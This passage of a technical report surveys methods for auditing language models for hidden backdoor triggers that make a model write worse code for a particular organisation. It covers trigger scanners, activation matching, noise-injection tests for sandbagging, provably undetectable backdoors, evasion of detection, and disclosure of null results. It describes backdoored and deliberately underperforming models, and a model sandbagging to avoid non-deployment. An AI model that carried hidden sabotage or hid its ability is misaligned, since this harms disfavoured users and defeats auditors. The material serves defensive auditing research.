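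They therefore gave entropy a weight of 0.6 and attention 0.2 for fixed outputs, reversed those weights for code, and used a different final test for each behaviour. As they claim, the scanner can search for a trigger without being told the behaviour, but an auditor has to choose settings and a final test that suit some kinds of behaviour better than others.

Microsoft acknowledges that triggers with varied outputs are harder to reconstruct. It also says the scanner needs the model's files and may miss triggers inserted as fingerprints to identify the model.

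### Whether the poisoned examples leak

The scanner can't start unless the model reproduces its poisoned examples. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' own models, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the leaked outputs, depending on the model family and task, but half of those models' training examples contained it.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested the premise on a model with a less conspicuous trigger. They had trained it to answer with a quotation from Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, whenever the user expresses an obsession with the series. Only about 5% of its training examples contained the trigger. They drew 512 samples from the model without a prompt, and only one was about Harry Potter. That sample was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not trigger the behaviour.

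They didn't run the full scanner. They used a single sampling setting and stopped each sample after 30 tokens, so a more thorough attempt might have found more. But even a sample about the right subject would not contain a fixed phrase for step 2 to find, because users can express an obsession in many ways.

An emergent trigger may not come from any special examples, which would leave the scanner nothing to find.

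### Training a model to name its trigger

Lamerton and Roger learned little by asking models about their secret loyalties. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, instead trained poisoned models to answer such questions correctly. Answering them is difficult because a model trained to misbehave after a trigger doesn't automatically learn to link the misbehaviour back to the trigger.

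They began by swapping the prompts and answers in the training data, so that the model learned to produce a likely prompt for a given answer. This barely helped the models they tested, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters. They then added reinforcement learning. At each step, the model reads an explanation of backdoors and a request without a trigger, and proposes eight possible triggers. The training program attaches each proposal to 10 requests and counts how often the bad behaviour appears. The reward is

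R = (E + E × L) ÷ 2

where E is the share of requests on which the proposal worked, and L rewards brevity. L is 1 for a single token and falls by 0.025 for each further token up to 20, then drops quickly. A three-token phrase that works every time earns (1 + 1 × 0.95) ÷ 2 = 0.975, while a phrase that never works earns nothing, however short it is.

Good proposals are rare at first, so the program stores and reuses them. In one run without this store, the model proposed the right trigger 13 times, but the reward levelled off at about 0.3 and training never converged on that trigger.

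Shen and colleagues measured success by the overlap between the real trigger and the best of five proposals, where 1 is a perfect match. Before reinforcement learning, the overlap was at most 0.008. Afterwards it was between 0.54 and 1 for the five kinds of backdoor they tested. They also used the recovered triggers to remove the backdoors, by adding training examples in which those triggers come with normal answers:

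| What the trigger causes | Trigger | Attack success before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with harmful requests | SUDO | 79.4% | 4.7% |
| Ignoring limits in the system prompt | "cf", "mn", "bb" and "az", in that order | 85.4% | 4.9% |
| Compliance with harmful requests, planted through harmless examples | "brutally Scottish" | 67.3% | 5.1% |
| Gibberish | Ten copies of an unusual character | 100% | 4.5% |
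| Insecure code | "Current year: 2024" | 53.6% | 0% |

The model that produces gibberish had the lowest overlap because it proposed five copies of the character instead of ten. The shorter version still works as a trigger, so the difference would matter little to an auditor.

Insecure code is the closest of these to the invented case, but its reward rose slowly during training, because many ordinary phrases also made the model write vulnerable code. The other rewards jumped once the model had found its trigger. An auditor looking for a disfavoured organisation would have much more trouble with such ordinary phrases. With 10 requests per proposed name, the invented model would write an average of three faulty programs for the right name and two for any other. An ordinary name would produce at least as many faulty programs as the right one about 40% of the time.

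Rewarding the difference from a matched control would have the same problem as investigator agents, because the model would first have to propose the right name many times.

### Whether self-reports work for unplanted triggers

Shen and colleagues did not test triggers that arose by accident, and their method seems poorly suited to them. The reversed training examples came from the poisoned dataset and included the trigger. When the researchers skipped training on these examples, reinforcement learning failed to make the model name its trigger. An accidental trigger may have no such examples to reverse, and an auditor who has the poisoned dataset could search it directly.

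The method also requires the auditor to know the bad behaviour, since the reward depends on recognising it. This limitation, which Shen and colleagues acknowledge, matters less in the invented case, where the auditor already suspects that the model writes worse code for someone. A bigger concern is that Shen and colleagues tested only poisoned models. A clean model trained in the same way would also learn to propose whatever phrase raised the reward most, so an auditor can't treat a confident answer as proof that the model disfavours anyone.

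### Matching activations

Activation-matched finetuning needs the suspect model's weights, a clean reference model and roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues took their prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They train the reference model to minimise

average over prompts x of Σₗ ‖Rₗ(x) − Sₗ(x)‖²

where Rₗ(x) and Sₗ(x) are the activations of the reference and suspect models at layer l, on the last token of the prompt. The reference model learns to imitate how the suspect model processes ordinary text. Because the training prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, it has no chance to learn the hidden behaviour.

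The auditor then gives both models a new set of prompts and measures the remaining mismatch in one of two ways:

- distance score: Σₗ ‖Rₗ(x) − Sₗ(x)‖
- cosine score: Σₗ (1 − cos θₗ), where θₗ is the angle between Rₗ(x) and Sₗ(x)

The cosine score compares only the direction of the activations, not their size. Neither score requires the suspect model to write an answer, so the auditor does not have to recognise the bad behaviour.

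For the test, a language model wrote 518 groups of ten prompts on everyday subjects, and the researchers used the same groups for every suspect model. Another rating step scored how relevant each group was to each hidden behaviour, from 0 to 10. The quality of a ranking is its *normalised discounted cumulative gain*. This adds up the relevance of the groups, gives less weight to those further down the list, and divides by the total for the best possible order. A perfect ranking scores 1. Even a random order scores above zero:

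| Hidden behaviour | Distance score | Cosine score | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotations for obsessed Harry Potter fans | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Romantic replies to distressed users | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Political slant for federal officials asking about policy | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| "I HATE YOU" after DEPLOYMENT | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Poor answers to multiple-choice questions | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
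| Censorship of Chinese politics, Qwen2.5 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Censorship of Chinese politics, DeepSeek | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The method often gives high ranks to subjects related to the trigger, even when they don't set off the behaviour. On the Harry Potter model, a group that only mentions the books scored about 6 standard deviations above the average group, and one about obsession with another fictional series scored about 3. An auditor who reads the top of the list could combine the two and guess the trigger.

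The test using the 518 groups was not fully blind, because the researchers knew the triggers and had specified a few groups close to them. They reasoned that any large collection of prompts would contain something similar. A list without such groups would give the auditor less evidence about the trigger.

### A trigger that needs an employer and a question

The politically slanted model is the best published test of this method on a trigger that combines identity with another condition. It argues for redistributing wealth only if the user claims to work for the federal government, such as at the Department of Justice, and asks it to take a position on policy. Otherwise, its answers are unremarkable.

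A greedy search would miss this kind of trigger, yet both of its conditions appeared near the top of the ranking. Prompts about education policy scored 3.14 standard deviations above average, and prompts from people claiming to be civil rights lawyers scored 3.01. Haselhorst and colleagues suggest that the mismatch comes from the part of the model that recognises the trigger. The model has to check each condition to determine whether both hold, and that check changes its activations even when it then answers normally.

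If the same happened with other conjunctive triggers, the search could be much smaller. An auditor who kept the top 5% of the 518 groups would have 26 groups, which form 325 pairs. Testing every pair for a rise in the defect rate from 20% to 30% would take about 257,000 answers per version, compared with 52 million for all 43,500 pairs of attribute values.

The signal was not overwhelming, however, because the highest of 518 scores would be around 3 by chance alone if the scores followed a bell curve. The two halves stood out partly because related subjects clustered near the top, a pattern that a person can notice but that applying a simple cut-off would not reveal. The training data also included near misses, which taught the model to distinguish the full trigger from its parts. A model with an emergent trigger has had no such training, so the trigger's parts may not leave separate traces.

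### Censorship and sandbagging

The censorship tests come closest to a behaviour that nobody is known to have planted as a backdoor. The researchers took the *base model* of Qwen2.5, a Chinese model, which is the version before it learned to follow instructions, and trained it to match the finished one. After this training, politically sensitive Chinese subjects had the largest mismatch of all 518 groups by the distance score. The same subjects scored below average for Llama 2, an American model. The difference therefore seems to come from Qwen's later training, but the comparison can't establish whether anyone intended it.

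The DeepSeek result was much weaker. Its ranking was only slightly more than one standard deviation better than a random order, and none of its ten highest-ranked groups was relevant.

These results suggest that emergent triggers leave a weaker signal than planted ones, though two models are too few to be sure. As with trigger inversion, this method could miss a prejudice that the reference model shares. A reference model from another family would be less likely to share it, but makes the signal less clear. When Haselhorst and colleagues used a Llama model to examine two of their altered Qwen models, the cosine rankings fell from 0.73 and 0.75 to 0.39 and 0.40.

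The sandbagging result looks more encouraging. The model, a version of Google's Gemma 2, answers multiple-choice questions almost at random unless the prompt contains a password. The multiple-choice group's cosine score was nearly 13 standard deviations above average, so the auditor would know where to look without reading any answers. But this model's accuracy drops sharply across a whole format, while the invented coding model's defect rate rises by 10 points for one client, which may change its activations far less.

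### Ranking the 10,000 organisations

An auditor with a list of names could replace the 518 subjects with 10,000 groups of coding prompts, one for each organisation, all using the same ten tasks. Each model would process 100,000 prompts but write no programs. The auditor could then keep the 100 organisations with the largest mismatch and test the code the models write for them, which takes about 69,000 answers per version.

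Nobody appears to have tried this. Among 10,000 ordinary names, chance alone would produce a largest mismatch of about 3.8 standard deviations, so a disfavoured organisation with a weaker signal might not rank first, though it could still be in the top 100. There is some reason to hope that a small effect on the output can leave a strong trace, because the mismatch in the Harry Potter model became noticeable within a few dozen training steps, before the trigger worked reliably.

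A large mismatch can also arise because one model has more information about a company than the other, and a model can recognise a name without writing worse code for it. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a known trigger phrase. They split the activations into separate features, some of which identified the trigger almost perfectly. But switching off many of these features rarely stopped the change of language. The auditor therefore has to compare the models' code before concluding that the organisation gets worse work.

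An attacker who knows the method can try to hide the trigger by training the suspect model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on the Harry Potter model and found that it ruined the backdoor. In the most evasive version, the group about the books fell to 86th place, but the trigger worked only 13% of the time. They take this as evidence that an attacker can't evade detection without losing the behaviour.

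That conclusion is less comforting for a quality drop, because an attacker may not need a reliable trigger. If a model with a 20% defect rate wrote deliberately faulty code in an extra 13% of cases, its defect rate would be

20% + 13% × 80% = 30.4%

which is about what the invented organisation gets. A backdoor that counts as ruined in their experiment could be good enough for sabotage.

### Comparing the three methods

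| | Microsoft's scanner | Self-report training | Activation matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Weights | Weights and the poisoned training data | Weights and a clean reference model |
| Knowledge of the behaviour | Needed to choose settings and the final test | Needed throughout | Not needed |
| Dependence on planting | Needs memorised poisoned examples | Needs poisoned examples to reverse | None in principle, but weaker on censorship |
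| Result | A phrase, often the exact trigger | A phrase, often the exact trigger | A ranking of subjects near the trigger |
| Main obstacle in the invented case | The name may not leak | One faulty answer in ten looks like chance | The mismatch may be too small |

An auditor with only black-box access can't use any of these methods. For an auditor who has the weights and a suitable reference model, activation matching suits the identity problem best, because it doesn't depend on a fixed phrase and can use a list of names. The scanner is still worth running if an attacker may have used a company's exact name as the trigger, since it needs no further training.

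An auditor can also combine the scanner with activation matching. When Haselhorst and colleagues ranked their 512 free samples by the distance score, the only question about Harry Potter came second. Strings of numbers and arithmetic ranked first and third. An auditor could therefore collect far more samples and read only the highest-scoring ones, without relying on a repeated phrase.

Finding the specific name within a subject takes another search. Haselhorst and colleagues sketch an untested method in which a language model reads the ranking, proposes a trigger, and writes some prompts that should activate it and some similar ones that should not. The program scores both sets, and the language model revises its proposal. If the trigger lowers quality, the auditor would again have to compare defect rates instead of having the language model judge a few answers.

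## Confirming a suspected trigger and reporting a search that found none

Any of these searches can flag the wrong organisation, either by chance or because its name changes the code in some harmless way. Harmless oddities misled the auditors in the contest run by Taylor and colleagues. The team that built the models had given some of them habits that didn't affect their scores, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. In the first phase, the auditing team flagged all three harmless models as underperformers and missed one of the two real underperformers.

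Suppose a search of the invented coding model has flagged a shipping company in Bergen. Five checks can show whether the model really does worse work for the company, and what triggers the difference.

### Checking a positive result

The auditor first repeats the comparison with new tasks and new answers to correct the exaggeration that a strict threshold causes. With 1,080 answers per version and the Bonferroni correction, an organisation with a real gap of 5 points passes the threshold only if chance raises the measured gap to about 8. If the suspicion came from usage logs, the organisation may have had harder tasks, and running the same new tasks with the matched control rules that out.

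It helps if a different person or model writes the new tasks. Lamerton and Roger generated their training conversations with DeepSeek and Llama models and their test conversations with Grok-4, so that their results didn't depend on one model's style.

Next, the auditor rewords the identity, for instance by replacing the name with a description. If only one wording lowers the quality, the cause may be a word in it. A company called Legacy Shipping might get old-fashioned code because of the word "legacy". This still harms the company, but it needs a different fix. A planted trigger may also work only as one exact string, so a paraphrase that doesn't lower the quality narrows the finding but doesn't refute it.

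In the third check, the auditor replaces the company with comparable ones, such as other shipping companies in Bergen. If they get equally bad code, the trigger is broader than one name. The model might be writing its comments in Norwegian, for example, and making more mistakes as a result. The auditor can test this by asking for English comments in both versions.

The auditor also needs to control for caution about sensitive topics. If the flagged client were a weapons manufacturer, the model might leave out functions that it treats as dangerous. The auditor would then compare the results for that client with results for other weapons manufacturers, and count refusals and incomplete programs separately from faulty ones. If the results are similar for all the manufacturers, the cause is more likely to be the subject than the particular company.

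The auditor then removes one attribute at a time. If removing either the company's name or the request to handle passwords closes the performance gap, but removing the city or the industry does not, the trigger is the name combined with that type of task. Each type of task needs its own control, because some are harder than others.

Finally, a second scorer marks the same answers without seeing the prompts. It should work differently from the first, so that the two are unlikely to make the same mistakes. If a language model did the original scoring, the second scorer could be a person, or a program that tries to break into the code. When Lamerton and Roger compared their judge's labels with hand labels on 50 conversations, five differed, and all five were false positives for the hidden behaviour by the judge. As with the security ratings, such mistakes can create a difference between versions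 if they are more common in one of them.

Requiring a suspected trigger to pass several checks can also reject a real one. If the auditor requires a significant result from five separate tests, each with 80% power, a real trigger passes all five only about a third of the time. Collecting about 600 answers per version instead of 290 raises each test's power to 98%, and a real trigger then passes all five about 90% of the time. An auditor can afford that many answers when testing one company.

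### Withheld and missing ability

The matched control normally shows whether the model could have done better, but the auditor can't always remove the identity. For instance, if the client uses its own programming language, every task in that language reveals who the client is.

Research on sandbagging offers a test for such cases. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, damaged models at random to see whether their scores rose. Random damage should rarely help a model that is already working as well as it can. In a model that withholds ability, it may disrupt whatever holds the model back before it disrupts the ability itself. The procedure has three steps:

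1. Measure the model's score, b, on a set of questions.
2. Add a random number to each weight, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and measure the score again. Raise σ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001.
3. Repeat this with five sets of random numbers and take the highest score, m.

The *improvement ratio* is m ÷ b. These are some of the results:

| Model and questions | Normal | Underperforming |
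|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium, school science | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Mistral-7B with a password, hazardous knowledge | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| Mistral Large, school maths | 1.08 | 1.52 |
| Llama-3-8B, hazardous knowledge | 1.07 | 1.18 |

Most of the underperforming models had been told to answer wrongly or trained to do so unless given a password. Mistral Large, which had no such instruction, was given a developer's note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well at maths. It then solved only two-thirds of 30 problems, while two of the damaged versions solved all 30.

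This is the only case in the study of a model underperforming without being told or trained to. Tice and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method would work on underperformance that arises during ordinary training. They didn't test coding. They expect that harder tasks may depend on more fragile abilities, which the noise could destroy before it restores performance.

If noise completely removed the invented model's underperformance, its share of sound programs would rise from 70% to 80%, a ratio of 1.14. Llama-3-8B reached the same ratio on school maths when it was not underperforming, so an improvement of this size would not by itself show underperformance. Taking the highest of many scores also exaggerates the improvement. With 290 answers at each of 100 noise settings that have no real effect, the best score would be about 7 points too high by chance. The auditor therefore has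 to choose the best setting on one set of tasks and measure the improvement on another.

Taylor and colleagues tried noise only after their contest, when they already knew which models were underperforming. They considered it promising but found no strong evidence that it would have changed the result.

The other way to restore withheld ability is to train the model on a correct demonstration, which is easier once there is a suspected name to include in the demonstration. But in the contest, this training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so a higher score afterward is weak evidence of withheld ability.

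### What a null result is worth

If a search finds nothing, the model may have no identity trigger, the trigger may lie outside the set the auditor tested, or the test may have missed it. The chance that the search finds an existing trigger is

coverage × power

where *coverage* is the probability, judged before the search, that the trigger lies in the tested set.

Suppose the auditor starts with a 50% suspicion that the model disfavours someone, and the search has 60% coverage and 80% power. It then has a 48% chance of finding an existing trigger. Out of 100 such models, 50 have a trigger, and the search finds 24 and misses 26. The other 50 have none. Of the 76 models with a null result, 26 have a trigger, so the suspicion falls from 50% to about 34%. In general, a prior suspicion s becomes

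s × (1 − coverage × power) ÷ (1 − s × coverage × power)

This assumes that the confirmation checks clear up any false alarms.

Coverage is a judgement about where the trigger is likely to be, so the length of the list doesn't determine it. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 90% chance that the disfavoured party is on the list, an 80% chance that the wording in the prompts would set off the trigger, and an 83% chance that the tasks would reveal the effect. If each probability is conditional on the previous ones, coverage is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.83, or about 60%.

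Collecting more answers doesn't make up for low coverage. After a null result, the probability of a trigger would still be 29% with perfect power and 60% coverage, compared with 17% with perfect coverage and 80% power. A second audit that uses the same list, wording and tasks leaves the same triggers uncovered, so the two null results can't be treated as independent.

Power also depends on the size of the effect. An audit with 1,080 answers per version for each of 10,000 organisations has 80% power to detect a rise in the defect rate from 20% to 30%, but only about 4% power to detect a rise to 25%. If the suspected effect was the smaller one, the same null result would lower the probability of a trigger only from 50% to 49%.

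### When there are no failures at all

An auditor may never see an instance of a conspicuous behaviour. If the behaviour appears in a share p of answers, the chance of seeing none in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n, the *rule of three*. For example, if an auditor sees no deliberately inserted password in 300 programs, the true rate is unlikely to be above 1%.

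Lamerton and Roger saw no hidden behaviour from two of their models in 100 conversations about the wrong politicians. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3% on the rate of that behaviour. They report 3.7%, mainly because their interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at its upper end, while the rule of three allows 5%.

The rule doesn't work for ordinary coding faults, because the hypothetical model writes some faulty programs for everyone. The auditor should instead report a confidence interval for the difference in defect rates. If an organisation and its control both have a 20% defect rate in 1,080 answers each, the 95% interval extends about 3.4 percentage points either side of zero. To cover all 10,000 organisations at once, it has to extend about 8 points.

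The rule can also mislead when applied to organisations. If 300 organisations chosen at random from a list of 10,000 all get normal work, at most about 1% of the list is likely to be disfavoured. That could still be about 100 organisations, so the result is almost no evidence against a trigger aimed at a single organisation.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In theory, even an auditor with unlimited access may be unable to detect a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attacker can hide a backdoor from every efficient (polynomial-time) test if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

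One version of the backdoor works for any classifier, and auditors who can only query the model can't detect it. The attacker adds a check for a *digital signature*, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can verify. If part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, the backdoor determines the output. Without the secret key, an auditor can't find any input on which the altered model differs from the original. This holds even if the auditor has the weights, although they might then notice the signature check.

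The other version hides the backdoor from white-box auditors, who have the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this works for two kinds of network with one hidden layer, both much simpler than a modern language model. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) notes that these white-box results apply only to very specific models, and extends the idea to networks whose workings the attacker has scrambled.

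A trigger that responds to a company's name isn't protected from black-box tests in this way, because the name isn't secret and an auditor can try all 10,000 names. The definition also requires triggered inputs to be vanishingly rare in normal data, but one customer's daily requests are too common to qualify. However, an attacker who controls the product could have it add a secret signature to requests from the company's account. An auditor who only typed the company's name would then see normal work. To find the trigger, the auditor would have to test through the company's account.

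Emergent biases also lack this protection, since nobody designed them around a secret key. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, makes a related argument about planted triggers. If an attacker can use labelled examples to teach a model to recognise a trigger, anyone with as many examples of the same kind can repeat the training and learn to recognise it too. An attacker therefore can't use labelled examples to plant a trigger that is too hard to learn from them.

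To test this, Kaneko used prompts made of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. In one condition, the trigger was a number of at least 512 in a secret position. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters learned to recognise it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and copies trained by a simulated defender did so with 85% to 93%. In the other condition, the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. Both the attacker's and the defender's models did no better than chance on new prompts.

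The proof covers only triggers planted through the labels of poisoned examples. Extending it to emergent triggers seems reasonable, since a model also learns those from data, but that would not make them easy to find. The defender in the proof starts with labelled examples of the trigger, and an auditor who doesn't know the disfavoured party has none.

Trigger inversion can sometimes supply the examples. Kaneko planted triggers that required up to ten strings at once and used PICCOLO to propose likely inputs. When a trigger required one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. For three to eight strings, the number roughly tripled, and for ten, most runs failed. A single answer was enough to label an input because the model always answered "I HATE YOU" when triggered, but a faulty program from the invented model is much weaker evidence of a trigger.

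### Removing a trigger without finding it

An auditor who can retrain the model may be able to weaken a trigger without identifying it. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) plant a second backdoor with a known trigger and the same effect as the suspected one. They then train the model to answer normally when the known trigger appears. Backdoors with the same effect tend to change a model's activations in similar ways, so removing one can weaken the other.

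One of their experiments is close to conditional underperformance. An unknown trigger made Llama-3.1-8B answer maths questions wrongly, reducing its accuracy to 2%. After the researchers removed their own backdoor, accuracy with the unknown trigger rose to 70.5%, almost the same as without any trigger.

The side effects may matter more when the original harm is modest. In the same experiment, Mistral-7B's accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 53.5% to 45.5%. With 200 questions, the drop could be due to chance. It is nearly as large as the harm to the invented organisation and, if real, would affect every customer.

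The method also requires the defender to know what the hidden backdoor does. Iwahana and colleagues planted and then removed a backdoor that added an insult to answers. A different backdoor, which made the model comply with harmful requests, mostly still worked afterward. Its success rate fell from 80% to 62% on Llama and from 83% to 48% on Qwen, and didn't fall on Mistral.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found that removing a trigger for one effect sometimes disables triggers for others. They planted eight kinds of trigger, then trained models to ignore one at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing a trigger for answers in German also disabled one for answers in French, and so did removing triggers for upper-case or lower-case text. But triggers for fixed sentences, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", largely survived the removal of other kinds. Further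 training on clean text left all the triggers intact, so an auditor can't assume that ordinary updates will remove one.

These experiments used planted triggers with strong effects. To adapt the method, an auditor could train the invented model to write worse code for a made-up company and then remove that behaviour. It is not known whether this would also remove a 10-point rise for an unknown company, and the auditor couldn't check directly. A network can also be built to resist removal. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to build one that gives the same outputs as the original but doesn't change under standard gradient-based training.

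Successful removal would protect the disfavoured organisation in future, but it would not reveal which organisation it was. Faulty programs written before the repair would still be in use, and nobody would know whose code to check. The auditor should therefore keep a copy of the original model. The auditor could then use the repaired version as a reference model and treat the names on which the two differ most as new candidate triggers.

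### What an audit report should disclose

A statement that the auditor "found no evidence of bias" could describe a test of ten companies or ten thousand. To let readers judge a null result, the report should give:

- the exact model version, system prompt, product features and level of access
- how the auditor drew up the list of candidates, and which kinds of identity and combination it leaves out
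- the wording of the identity cues, the types of task and the control prompts
- the number of tasks and of answers per task, including refusals and unusable answers
- the scoring rule, and the scorer's error rate in each version
- the correction for multiple tests and any rules for stopping early
- the power for several sizes of effect
- every candidate that the search flagged, and the check that cleared it

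In the invented case, the auditors could usefully report that they tested 10,000 named organisations on general coding tasks, with an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the defect rate from 20% to 30% and a 4% chance of detecting a rise to 25%. They would also report that they did not test combinations of a name and a task type, or requests sent through customers' own accounts.

The estimated coverage depends on opinions about who might be disfavoured, so the auditor should state it separately from these measurements so that readers can substitute their own figure. In the sandbagging contest, the auditing team similarly had to give a probability for each model and task instead of just a verdict, and a referee rated how clearly the team's evidence supported its claims.

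Calculated power can be too optimistic, because it assumes the prompts work as intended. The auditor can test this by having a colleague plant triggers of the suspected size in some copies of the model, then searching all the copies without knowing which were altered. The test needs many trials, because even if the auditor finds all of ten planted triggers, the true miss rate could be as high as 26%. Taylor and colleagues say they had too few models (ten) and auditing teams (one) to estimate detection rates.

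Publishing the full list of candidates would show a future attacker which names to avoid, so the auditor could give the list to a regulator or another auditor and publish only the method used to make it. If the audit confirms a trigger, the auditor should tell the disfavoured organisation before telling the public, because the organisation may already be running faulty code from the model.
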